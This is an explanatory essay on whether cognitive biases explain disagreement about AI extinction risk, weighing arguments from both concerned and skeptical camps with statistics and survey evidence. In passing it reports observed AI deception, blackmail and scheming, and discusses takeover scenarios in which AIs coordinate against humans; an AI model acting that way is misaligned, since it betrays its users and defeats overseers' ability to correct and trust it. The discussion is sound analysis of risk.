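# Cognitive biases in judgments of AI risk, and what arguments from bias can show

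## What does it mean to call a view of AI risk biased?

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe. Informed people's estimates of it differ by a factor of hundreds. People who disagree about the risk argue about AI itself, but they also attribute their opponents' views to cognitive bias, a tendency of human judgment to err in one direction.

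Suppose two people have both read the arguments, and one, from the concerned camp, puts AI risk at 20%, while the other, a skeptic, puts it at 0.1%. The skeptic thinks the concerned person has fallen for a gripping story about the end of the world and enjoys having a part in it. The concerned person thinks the skeptic can't picture something that has never happened, and would rather not try. Both explanations sound plausible, but you could accept both without learning anything about AI.

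The two numbers are roughly the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In spring 2023 the institute brought together eleven concerned experts and eleven skeptics. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, usually on questions that resolve within about two years. After eight weeks, each group could summarize the other's case well. By then the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

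In the comments, a superforecaster who had not taken part suggested that AI safety people might be biased because they would be among the most important people in history if they were right, and because stories of apocalypse and salvation give people a sense of meaning. The skeptics, on this account, had little to lose by changing their minds. This is a bias argument, an argument that a belief deserves less weight because a bias probably produced it. An object-level argument is about AI itself, for instance whether AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.

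### Bias and noise

Bias is one kind of error, and noise is another. Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* with Daniel Kahneman, illustrate the difference in a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club. They ask readers to imagine two teams of five shooters. One team's shots all land below and to the left of the bullseye. That team has a bias, because its members share the same error. The other team's shots also miss, but they scatter around the bullseye in every direction. Noise is this kind of scatter in judgments.

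In statistics the bias of a method of estimation is the average estimate it yields minus the true value. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, a review by two psychologists, give the usual formula for how the two kinds of error combine:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

In the statistical sense, bias is the average error across many estimates, and variance is how widely those estimates scatter around their average. A single wrong estimate could come from a biased method or from an unbiased one with high variance. The concerned person and the skeptic have each made only one estimate of AI risk, so an error in either estimate would not by itself show bias.

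People tend to underestimate noise, the random scatter in judgments, as a source of error. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Ville Satopää, Barbara Mellers and colleagues modeled the results of a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. They separated the effects of bias, noise, and how much valid information forecasters had extracted. Knowledge at Wharton, which interviewed Mellers and Satopää, reported that noise affected accuracy much more than expected. Two people may therefore disagree because one of them is biased, because their judgments are noisy, or because one of them knows more. An argument from bias leaves out the last two possibilities.

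A biased method can also be more accurate than an unbiased one. Hahn and Harris use the example of estimating how common a disease is from a small sample. Suppose the true rate is 30% and a researcher looks at five people. Reporting the rate in the sample is unbiased, since the average over many samples is 30%, but a typical sample misses by about 20 percentage points. A second researcher initially assumes that all rates are equally likely, then updates on the same five people. This method's estimates average about 36%, so it is biased, but it typically misses by only about 16 points. (For rates very close to zero, the unbiased method is more accurate.) Now suppose none of the five has the disease. The unbiased estimate is then zero, and the biased one is one in seven. Neither formula is a sensible way to estimate AI risk, but the example shows that an estimate that is unbiased in this technical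 sense can put the probability of something that has never happened at zero.

### Odds and log-odds

Percentage points are a poor scale for measuring the size of a bias. Adding one point hardly changes the concerned person's estimate but multiplies the skeptic's by eleven, from 0.1% to 1.1%.

Odds work better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

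| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 20% | 1 to 4 (0.25) | −1.39 |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 1 to 999 (about 0.001) | −6.91 |
| Gap | 19.9 points | a factor of about 250 | 5.52 |

Odds are useful here because evidence multiplies them. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, a person multiplies their starting odds by how much more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If they judge one piece of evidence to be twice as strong as it is, and the rest correctly, their odds end up twice as high as they should be. This moves the concerned person from 20% to 33% and the skeptic from 0.1% to 0.2%. On the log-odds scale, where multiplication becomes addition, the bias adds 0.69 for both people, even though the changes in percentage points are very different.

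The project's results also look different on this scale. The concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the skeptics' rose by only 0.02, so the skeptics seem to have hardly moved. In log-odds, the shifts were 0.29 and 0.18, which are much closer in size.

The same arithmetic shows why a charge of bias needs an effect size, a measure of how much the bias changes the judgment. Without one, nobody can work out how far to revise an estimate. The gap of 5.52 is about eight doublings of the odds, so if the skeptic shows that some bias has doubled the concerned person's odds, that accounts for about an eighth of the disagreement. Correcting even an enormous bias, one that had inflated those odds tenfold, would leave the concerned person at 2.4%, still 24 times the skeptic's figure. If the skeptic's odds were instead ten times too low, the corrected estimate would be about 1%.

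### Incoherent or wrong

People use "biased" for two failings that call for different evidence. The psychologist Kenneth Hammond distinguished them as a lack of coherence and a lack of correspondence (Dunwoody 2009, *Introduction to the special issue*). Judgments are coherent if they fit together by the rules of logic and probability, and have correspondence if they match the world.

We can show that someone's estimates are incoherent without knowing the true risk. If someone gives a 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 and a 15% chance that anything at all does, the estimates are inconsistent, because the second includes the first. Estimates are also incoherent if a person answers 5% to a question on Monday and 0.1% to the same question in different words on Tuesday, having learned nothing in between.

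Such a conflict reveals an error, but not which answer to keep or whether an estimate is too high or too low. A bias argument has to establish that direction, because its purpose is to push an estimate up or down. Coherence also guarantees very little, since the two people with estimates of 20% and 0.1% could each have consistent beliefs.

The evidence is mixed on how closely the two failings go together in practice. In the tests in *How generalizable is good judgment*, superforecasters were at least as coherent as both less accurate forecasters and undergraduates with no forecasting experience, so people who forecast accurately tend to be at least decent at coherence. But Hahn and Harris describe computer simulations of people who average the probabilities of two events when they should multiply them. Averaging breaks the rules of probability, but it can do about as well as the correct method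 when the person knows the separate probabilities only roughly.

Systematic error is the more serious charge, and showing it requires a known truth to compare judgments with, which is sometimes available. Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), cites a study of physicians who examined 1,531 patients with a cough. When the physicians were most confident of pneumonia, they gave it an average probability of 88%, but fewer than 20% of those patients had it. Because the researchers had many judgments and a diagnosis for each, they could see that the physicians erred in one direction, toward overestimating the probability.

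Nothing like this is available for AI risk. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. If 2100 arrives without a catastrophe, the skeptic will have given that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the concerned person 80%, so the evidence will favor the skeptic by a factor of only 1.25. That is small compared with their initial disagreement, a factor of 250, and getting it will have taken most of a century.

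Hahn and Harris set three conditions for showing that a way of judging is biased at the expense of accuracy. The error has to appear on average, hold across a broad range of cases, and do some harm. They think most psychological research on bias fails at least one of these. Their example for the second condition is that people give too little weight to base rates, the background frequencies of events. A researcher who studies only rare diseases will see people conclude too readily from a positive test that they are ill, while one who studies only common conditions will see people who are too hesitant. The two would report opposite biases, though both would have found the same insensitivity to base rates. AI risk is a single question at one point in the range of cases, so judgments about it are very poor evidence of a general tendency.

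When researchers don't know the true value, they can compare people's judgments with a model of ideal reasoning. This works well for colored chips drawn from a bag, because everyone agrees how much each chip should count, but the two camps on AI risk disagree about how much each consideration should count.

### Reasoning, incentives and selection

A set of opinions can be lopsided for reasons other than faulty thinking. Hahn and Harris divide a judgment into three stages: gathering evidence, forming an estimate from it, and reporting the estimate. A bias in reasoning enters at the first or second stage. A skeptic who reads only other skeptics may weigh what they say fairly and still reach a wrong estimate. Motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants to reach, distorts the second stage.

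An incentive is a reward for holding or voicing a view. An employee of an AI company has a financial incentive to give a low estimate of AI risk, and a researcher funded by an AI safety grant has one to give a high estimate. The incentive may distort their reasoning. They may also reason well but shade the number they give in public, so that it misstates a sound belief. Showing that someone has a financial incentive doesn't show that it affected what they believe or say.

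A selection effect is a distortion that arises from who enters a group or sample, regardless of how well its members reason. People who find the case for AI catastrophe convincing are more likely to work on preventing it, so a survey of AI safety researchers would return high estimates of the risk even if every respondent reasoned perfectly. People who dismiss the case have less reason to avoid jobs building AI, which would skew a survey of AI developers toward low estimates.

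A participant in the project replied to the superforecaster's comment by asking why anyone would call the skeptics people "with no particular reason to be biased" when the institute had picked them for assigning AI risk a low probability. The concerned group was also selected, through referrals from the wider effective altruism community and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. This selection doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, but it does mean that the gap between the groups' medians was there by design, and that the failure to persuade eleven chosen skeptics is weaker evidence than a failure to persuade eleven superforecasters drawn at random would be.

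### Whose bias?

Bias arguments also differ in whom they are aimed at. "I may be biased" is a first-person argument. Yudkowsky makes one in the 2008 chapter, where he recalls his earlier forecast of a 90% chance that AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018. He calls it "complete gibberish." People who make first-person arguments have some access to the reasoning in question and a reason to fix it. But they may notice a bias without removing it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2023) reports that people can see such reasoning in themselves and approve of it. This matters for AI risk because both camps think lives are at stake.

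"You are biased" is a second-person argument, and the forum comment about AI safety people comes close to it. The speaker has to guess at someone else's reasoning and usually wants to win. Most of the objections, including those of the writer Scott Alexander, are to this form. A third-person argument is about a whole population. For example, Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. This kind of argument isn't aimed at anyone in particular, and researchers can at least in principle test it with a survey or an experiment. But a tendency of the average person may be weak or absent in someone who has spent 80 hours on the question, which was the median for the skeptics in the institute's project.

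### Where the vocabulary came from

The terms in these arguments mostly go back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologists who began the heuristics-and-biases program in the 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut that gives quick and usually decent answers. Biases are the predictable errors that heuristics produce.

Psychologists in the 1960s had taken a more quantitative approach, showing people chips from bags of known composition and measuring how far their beliefs moved compared with Bayes' rule. People moved in the right direction, but too little. Tversky and Kahneman instead looked for simple problems on which a particular pattern of answers would break the rules of probability or decision theory, with no need to measure anything. Hahn and Harris credit them with a genius for this, but point out that such demonstrations don't show how much the error harms people in everyday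 life. The same problem arises when someone applies a bias from that literature to AI risk. The experiments are much better at showing that an effect exists than at showing whether it would shift a judgment by 0.1 or 3 units of log-odds in a new setting.

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied the program to global catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft in *Two draft papers*, an email sent to several mailing lists that June, and asked readers to report gross mistakes. The finished chapter appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković. It covers asteroids, engineered viruses and physics disasters as well as AI. Yudkowsky argued that a committee assessing a possible physics disaster, for example, needs both physicists and someone who knows how judgment fails, and that ideally one person would have both kinds of expertise.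 The chapter's stated purpose was the modest one of intriguing readers into learning more.

The chapter covers ten effects: availability, hindsight bias, black swans, the conjunction fallacy, confirmation bias, anchoring (with the related "contamination" effects), the affect heuristic, scope neglect, overconfidence and bystander apathy. Yudkowsky uses most of them to explain why people do too little about existential risks, though some, such as the appeal of vivid and detailed scenarios, can make frightening predictions seem too likely as easily as reassuring ones. He also warns readers against having too much fun accusing others of bias, and tells them to deal with an opponent's factual errors first.

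Others were already using the language of bias to question predictions of catastrophe. At the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference in Oxford in July 2008, James Hughes gave a talk called "Avoiding Millennialist Cognitive Biases," about habits of thought that accompany visions of the end of the world across cultures. Neither side could cite experiments on how people think about existential risks. Yudkowsky acknowledges in his chapter that no such experimental literature existed yet, says that it should, and therefore keeps to well-documented errors from general psychology.

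## Which biases could make people worry too much?

To explain the whole gap between the concerned person and the skeptic, a bias would have to multiply the concerned person's odds by about 250. Skeptics point to vivid stories, dread of new technology, the rewards of believing in an apocalypse, and hostility to minds unlike our own as possible sources of bias. A researcher who takes AI risk seriously has added another, the habit of treating every force as unlimited.

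### Vivid stories

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic. It goes wrong when examples are memorable for some reason other than being common, such as drama or heavy news coverage.

The classic evidence is about causes of death. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, gave 106 pairs of causes to 111 students and to 77 members of the League of Women Voters, whom they considered among the best-informed citizens in town. For each pair, participants said which cause killed more Americans, and how many times more. Some of the average answers were very wrong.

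| Ratio of deaths | True ratio | Students | League members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents to diabetes | 1.4 | 356 | 100 |
| All diseases to all accidents | 15.4 | 1.6 | 11.6 |
| Asthma to tornadoes | 21 | 0.36 | 3.5 |
| Stroke to all accidents | 1.85 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The students' answer in the first row is too high by a factor of 250, which happens to be the size of the whole gap over AI risk. So people who guess at frequencies without data can make errors large enough to matter for AI risk. But these are some of the worst answers in the study, and the better-informed League members did better on all four. In a later experiment, telling participants about the biases and asking them to avoid these errors didn't help.

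News coverage seemed to explain people's errors. The newspaper the researchers analyzed reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common. In a follow-up study, Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers. According to Yudkowsky, the correlations between selective reporting and people's errors were .85 and .89, where 1 would be a perfect match.

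This explanation now looks much weaker. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) notes that the original researchers never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death more than quiet ones. Pachur ran that test on their data and on two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland. Dramatic deaths got too much coverage in all three, including the Swiss data, which counted deaths that people remembered from movies and novels. But only the original American participants overestimated those deaths correspondingly. Together, the three datasets were evidence against such a distortion. People seemed to rely more on deaths in their own social circles than on the media. The samples were small, at 74, 45 and 85 people. Pachur also compared only how people ranked the causes, so the analysis could have missed errors in how far apart they placed them. Still, this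 was the best-known evidence that coverage distorts judgments of risk, and most of it didn't replicate.

Fiction is often blamed for excessive worry about AI. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson, a prominent skeptic, mentions our long history of speculating about conflicts with robots and attributes part of the fear of AI to prejudice. Some people who are concerned about AI also think fiction affects people's views. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, suggests writing science fiction about the dangers as one way to slow AI down, and thinks such stories have helped several times already. If she is right, stories do influence people, but they could be raising estimates of the risk from too low to about right.

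Fiction could inflate estimates of AI risk only if people counted films as evidence, and Pachur's results suggest that they pay some attention to where their examples come from. The films would also have to make extinction seem likely, but in most stories of a robot uprising humanity wins. Nobody knows a victim of an AI takeover, so if people judge the risk by their own social circles, availability should make the catastrophe seem too unlikely, which is also Yudkowsky's reply. The University of Zurich reports that in experiments with over 10,000 people, participants worried more about job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, so decades of films about killer robots haven't made extinction the public's main worry about AI.

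This doesn't rule out an effect on particular people. But someone who first came across the idea in a film may have later reached an estimate of 20% through arguments about how AI systems acquire goals, and those arguments would still need an answer.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Public fear of a hazard often bears little relation to how many people it kills. *Perception of risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews research on this, including work using the psychometric approach he helped develop. In this approach, people rate hazards on scales such as how familiar, controllable or dreadful they are, and researchers look at which ratings correlate with perceived risk. In an early study of 30 hazards, ratings of dread and lethality predicted people's judgments of risk almost perfectly. People rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, seeing it as involuntary,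 unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. An AI catastrophe would presumably score about as badly.

But "risk" on these scales isn't a probability. A person who rates extinction as a greater risk than car accidents may be thinking about how bad extinction would be, not how likely it is. Dread could make the concerned person care twice as much about AI without changing their 20% estimate.

Dread inflates estimates of AI risk only if it affects people's judgment of probability. People who see a technology as risky tend to see it as less useful too, even though a technology can be both useful and dangerous. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes this pattern as consistent across fields such as gene technology and nuclear energy. One explanation is that people judge both risk and usefulness from a general good or bad feeling about the technology.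 If so, dread could plausibly raise their estimate of probability. The study also found that academic AI experts saw less risk in AI than the public did. In forming an overall opinion of AI, the experts gave risk about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half as much. But the study measured perceived risk in general, so it doesn't show whether dread raises anyone's estimate of the probability of extinction.

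The AI researchers who have thought most about extinction risk don't fit the pattern very well. In the survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), those who had thought a lot about whether AI could cause human extinction gave it a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. On a separate question about the long-run effects of human-level AI, the first group also gave a higher median probability to an extremely good outcome, 15% compared with 10%. If a general bad feeling about AI explained their higher estimates of extinction, it should have lowered their estimates of an extremely good outcome.

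The same survey fits poorly with the idea that concern is a fear of the unknown, which should fade as people learn more. So does *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which surveyed AI experts. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with the term. Familiarity with technology in general may have the opposite effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, describes an online study in which people who knew more about technology had more favorable views of AI's large-scale impact, as did people who were less neurotic.

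These are correlations, and people who are already worried are more likely to learn the vocabulary of AI safety, so the surveys don't show that learning about AI safety makes people more concerned. The 9% and 5% are also only 0.63 apart in log-odds, which is a little less than a doubling of the odds. But a skeptic who thinks concerned people would worry less if they knew more needs evidence for that, and the surveys of experts suggest the opposite.

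People who are worried about AI can also defend dread itself, since a catastrophe that nobody chose and nobody could reverse deserves a bad score on those scales. Unfamiliarity can also be a good reason for uncertainty, because without statistics an estimate of 0.1% is as hard to justify as one of 20%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein contrast car accidents, which have extensive statistics, with hazards that were new at the time, such as recombinant DNA research.

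### Apocalypse, importance and money

Other explanations are based on what people gain from worrying. The superforecaster who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's project named two rewards: a sense of importance, and a story of apocalypse and salvation.

Such stories are popular. The psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans, and about a third agreed that the world would end within their lifetime, according to UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*. Those who thought that the end was near and that humans would cause it saw more risk in global threats and supported more extreme action against them. The threats included technological ones, according to the abstract of the paper, *End of world beliefs are common*.

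But this is roughly what we would expect from people with consistent beliefs, since anyone who thinks humans will soon end the world should see a lot of risk in what humans are doing. To show a bias, a skeptic would need to find people who expected an apocalypse before they had heard of AI risk, and show that they then estimated that risk to be higher than other people who read the same arguments did.

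Billet also told the German broadcaster DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse, and expect a utopia afterwards, can tolerate threats that distress others. This makes the wish to feel important a more believable motive, since it suggests that the belief has a psychological benefit. It doesn't show that the benefit leads to the belief, because someone might become convinced of a danger for good reasons and then find comfort in having a part to play.

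Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also makes the comparison with religion. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he tells readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means both believing that doom is inevitable and thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He says that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, often through sensationalist social media accounts. They sounded like religion or science fiction, he says, and called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it.

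Much of this is a complaint about who got the most attention, which is a selection effect, and about how they talked. Amodei makes this complaint without dismissing the risk. He thinks the world was "considerably closer to real danger" in 2026 than in 2023, and he considers prophecies of salvation unhelpful for basically the same reasons as prophecies of doom. Even so, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accuses him of false balance and of striking down anyone who speaks too plainly about the danger.

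How people act can help show whether they merely enjoy a prediction of doom. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from before December 2012, when the Mayan calendar was due to reset. One person in seven believed that the end of the world was near, and 8% named that month. Few of them seem to have lost sleep or taken out large loans in the belief that they would never have to repay them. Climate scientists who predict catastrophe behave quite differently, according to the essay. By this test, people who change careers to work on AI safety look sincere. But sincere people can still be wrong, and a motive they don't notice could still influence them.

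Money is a more ordinary motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the most prominent centers for studying AI safety, as a wealthy believer in putting the far future first. It also quotes the historian David Brock, who calls fears like these "wishful worries", meaning worries about problems that would be nice to have. Donors give money away, so the financial incentive to worry falls mostly on the people whose salaries they fund.

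AI companies have a different incentive, because a warning that a product could threaten civilization also advertises how powerful the product is. Quartz hinted at a conflict of interest when it described Amodei's warning as "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital." But Amodei points out that there are trillions of dollars a year to be made from AI, which makes even simple restraints hard to pass. A company that expects a share of that money has a reason to play the risk down. Without more evidence, we can't say whether the commercial motive leads companies to overstate or understate the risk on balance.

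If working for a company shifted researchers' beliefs about extinction, researchers in industry and academia should give different answers. *Thousands of AI Authors* found that the median probability of extinction was 5% in both groups. This is only a rough check, because the two groups mix with each other and academics have funders too. It also doesn't test for this bias in chief executives or the staff of safety organizations, who are the people usually accused of it.

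### Us and them

Hanson's main explanation is that people side with humanity against AI as they might side with their own nation against foreigners. In 2023 he recorded about a dozen hour-long conversations about AI risk. He concluded in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that the single factor that best explained the range of opinion was how far people "other" the AIs. In his account, people who feel more partial toward humans expect AIs to be more selfish and deceptive, and better at organizing a violent revolution together. He says they also tend to believe in a human essence that will keep future people recognizably like us.

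Overcoming Bias' *Defy Your Neck-Hairs* argues that humans evolved to be wary of difference because natural selection often rewarded creatures for favoring those similar to themselves over rivals who differed. Quillette's earlier essay *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017) makes a similar argument. Before courts and laws existed, strangers were always a potential threat, and even an abandoned campsite could cause alarm because it was evidence of unfamiliar minds. Hanson thinks this wariness misfires with AI. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that AIs will inherit much of human culture, so we should think of them as descendants, and evolution favors caring about descendants even when they are strange.

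Hanson offers no experimental evidence for this. He argues that the views he lists tend to go together, which he says would be puzzling unless partiality were driving them. But a single belief about AI would be enough to produce the whole cluster, without any tribal feeling. Someone who thinks that current training methods don't reliably give AI systems human values will expect AIs to be more alien and more deceptive than future humans, and will want tighter control over them. Hanson grants that causality can go both ways, and that seeing differences can lead to othering.

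The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written the most careful reply. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, reconstructs the argument in three steps:

1. Concerned people fear future AIs more than future humans, because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or to have values that would make the future worthless.
2. Neither of those things is true.
3. So the greater fear is arbitrary favoritism toward one's own group.

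The argument depends on its second step, which is a claim about AI itself. If AIs really would be more dangerous than future humans, the extra fear is justified whatever its source. Otherwise, the skeptic is already right, and partiality only explains why other people got it wrong. Hanson's theory does give someone who is unsure about the second step some reason to distrust their gut feelings about what AIs will want, but he doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

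Carlsmith doesn't think that Hanson has established the second step. Training AIs to fit into the human economy might not give them values like ours, and laws that protect humans might not hold once AIs have most of the hard power. In 2023 Hanson could also write that nobody had seen AIs develop or express substantially hostile intentions, but by January 2026 Amodei was listing deception, blackmail and scheming among the behaviors that researchers had observed in AI systems. And people who worry about AI often seem unlikely to be bigoted against it. Carlsmith says that committed worriers such as Yudkowsky are generally happy to care about AI welfare and don't mind that AI minds run on silicon.

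A commenter on Carlsmith's essay drew attention to Hanson's point that people tend to see members of another group as alike. Many stories of AI takeover assume that AIs will act together. Smart people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they banded together, but they don't, because they don't think of themselves as a team. If AIs also have conflicting interests, they will find a takeover hard to coordinate, and AIs trained to catch deception might report one another. Another commenter replied that this seems to assume many AIs that are reliably on our side, and that without them things could go just as badly even if the AIs never unite. The assumption that AIs will unite is easier to test than other parts of Hanson's argument, and a skeptic can question it without calling anyone prejudiced.

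Partiality might also affect how bad people think it would be for AIs to replace humanity. Hanson expects each generation to displace the one before it, with or without AI, and doesn't see strong reasons to mind much if the successors are artificial. Two people could agree that there is a 20% chance of AIs replacing humanity and disagree about whether that would be a tragedy. Removing a bias from either person's forecast wouldn't settle their dispute, because it would be about values.

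### Forces without limits

Grace proposes a different kind of bias, in how people reason about AI rather than how they feel about it. In the same essay that recommends science fiction, she suggests that people who think about AI risk treat "any force that isn't zero" as "arbitrarily intense". For example, if there is some pressure to build AI systems that pursue goals, they assume that extremely goal-driven systems will arrive extremely fast. If a regulation won't stop every dangerous project, they consider it worthless. She calls this a weak guess and "very possibly an unfair diagnosis", and she offers no data on how common the habit is.

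She does have examples of strong incentives that turned out to be limited. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, despite the overwhelming economic and humanitarian case for antibiotics. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

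Whether the habit leads to a large error depends on the numbers. One of Grace's examples is a feedback loop, such as AI that speeds up AI research. If each improvement leads to another half as large, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or twice the first improvement. If each is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the first. But if each is at least as large as the last, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. So "arbitrarily strong" is badly wrong for some loops and close to right for others. Amodei reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and is substantially speeding up its work on the next systems. This shows that there is a loop, but not how large each improvement is compared with the one before.

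Regulation works in a similar way. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of stopping each dangerous project, independently of the others, and a single project that gets through is enough to cause a catastrophe. Calling the rule worthless would be a serious mistake if there were three projects, since the chance of catastrophe would be 49%, but nearly correct if there were thirty, since it would be 99.9%. A concerned person can accept Grace's general point and still think that a particular safeguard is close to useless, but they need to say roughly how many attempts they expect.

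Amodei makes a related criticism of the argument that AIs will inevitably seek power because power helps with almost any goal. He thinks pessimists mistake this "vague conceptual argument" for a proof. They assume that an AI will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, while Anthropic's researchers find that models have a range of humanlike motivations. Amodei still considers it plausible that some AIs will turn out destructive for less clear-cut reasons.

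Correcting for this habit would probably matter most for people who are nearly certain of catastrophe, because someone who treated every dangerous force as unlimited and every safeguard as useless should end up close to 100%. The concerned person's 20% allows for a large chance that the forces are weak or the safeguards work, although the habit could still have inflated one part of the reasoning behind it.

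## Which biases could make people worry too little?

The gap between the two estimates could also come from biases that make the skeptic's odds too low. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch listed several of them for a draft of a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, but he published the list separately some years later. Many bias experiments had failed to replicate by 2018, so he chose effects that he thought had held up: the illusion of control, scope insensitivity, escalation of commitment, the mere-exposure effect and optimism bias. His evidence was mostly reviews that pool many published experiments. Several of these reviews date from before 2000, and pooling published experiments leaves out failures that were never published, so the list is a better guide to which effects to consider than to how strong they are.

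### Events without precedent

People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance, even when subsidies push its price far below what the risk would justify. Yudkowsky quotes a 1962 study by Robert Kates, who called such people "very much prisoners of their experience." They seemed to worry only about losses no larger than those from floods they had recently lived through. Dams and levees can make this worse. They make floods rarer, so people take fewer precautions, and the floods that still come do so much damage that the average yearly damage rises.

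Experts can make the same mistake. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose founders included two winners of the Nobel Prize in economics, borrowed $125 billion against $4.72 billion of its own capital. In 1998 markets moved in a way its historical model had treated as nearly impossible, and the fund lost more than $500 million in one day.

Yudkowsky extends the idea to extinction, which has no precedent, but he gives no figure for how much the bias lowers people's estimates of the risk. The comparison with floods is also imperfect, because an AI catastrophe isn't a larger version of a regular event. A river that floods a little every few years will sometimes flood a lot, and hydrologists can estimate how often.

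Whether a skeptic is making this mistake depends on how they use the clean record. If no AI system so far has been capable of killing everyone, then a clean record is equally likely whether future systems are dangerous or safe, so it shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. A skeptic who finds it reassuring anyway is reasoning like the people on the flood plain. But a skeptic who thinks capable systems will be easy to control is making an argument about the systems themselves, and the flood studies don't affect that argument.

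Skeptics can reasonably reply that claims of danger need evidence. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics tell them that their work on AI will destroy the world, complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, relies on "vague theoretical arguments" and parables. A case for an unprecedented event has to rely partly on theory. But people have made theoretical cases for plenty of disasters that never came, so it is usually sensible to be hard to persuade by theory alone, although this habit fails badly when the theory is right.

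### Optimism

In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 events with those of their classmates. On average, they thought they were less likely than others to experience the bad events and more likely to experience the good ones. Critch suggests that AI developers could be optimistic in the same way, thinking their own system is safer than other people's or expecting it to harm some people but never themselves.

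Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that much of this optimism may be a statistical artifact. Suppose that 5 students in 100 will get a disease, and that each student knows whether they will. The average risk is 5%. The 95 healthy students correctly answer that their risk is a little below average, say −1 on a scale from −3 to +3. The other five are far above average, but the scale stops at +3. The average answer is −0.8, which looks like optimism even though nobody has made a mistake. With rare good events, the same arithmetic makes accurate people look pessimistic, and some studies had found apparent pessimism about such events.

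The criticism also applies to AI companies, because if one company is extremely reckless, nearly all the others could truthfully call themselves safer than average. But the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, reports that American AI companies each claim to be the only one that would deploy self-improving AI morally, which can be true of at most one of them.

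None of this explains a skeptic's estimate of 0.1%. Extinction would kill everyone, so the skeptic can't expect to be luckier than other people.

People are also too optimistic about their own plans. Yudkowsky describes a study of psychology students who predicted when they would finish their honors theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 days longer than they had expected and seven days longer than their worst-case predictions. In a related study, only 45% finished by the date they had been 99% sure of meeting. AI developers who expect to solve safety before they need it could be making this error. But building the dangerous systems may also take longer than they expect, so overoptimistic planning raises the danger only if safety work is delayed more than those systems are.

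### Exponential growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria reported in 1975 that people greatly underestimate exponential growth when they extrapolate it by intuition. It wasn't unusual for two-thirds of participants to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth didn't help, and people with everyday experience of growth processes did no better.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio says he has met people who talk as though AI will stay at its current level forever. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match humans at more or less any intellectual task. In *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argues that researchers who call AGI decades away are judging how long it would take them to build it with the tools they already have. He asked on Twitter how far back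 in time you would have to go for one graduate student today to be able to match, in a week, what the whole field could then do with neural networks. The most common answer was five years.

Something that doubles every year takes 3.3 years to grow tenfold, so a person who guesses a tenth of the right value is only 3.3 years behind. That delay hardly matters for a question about extinction by 2100, unless it leaves too little time to prepare. Bengio thinks it might, since laws and treaties can take years or decades.

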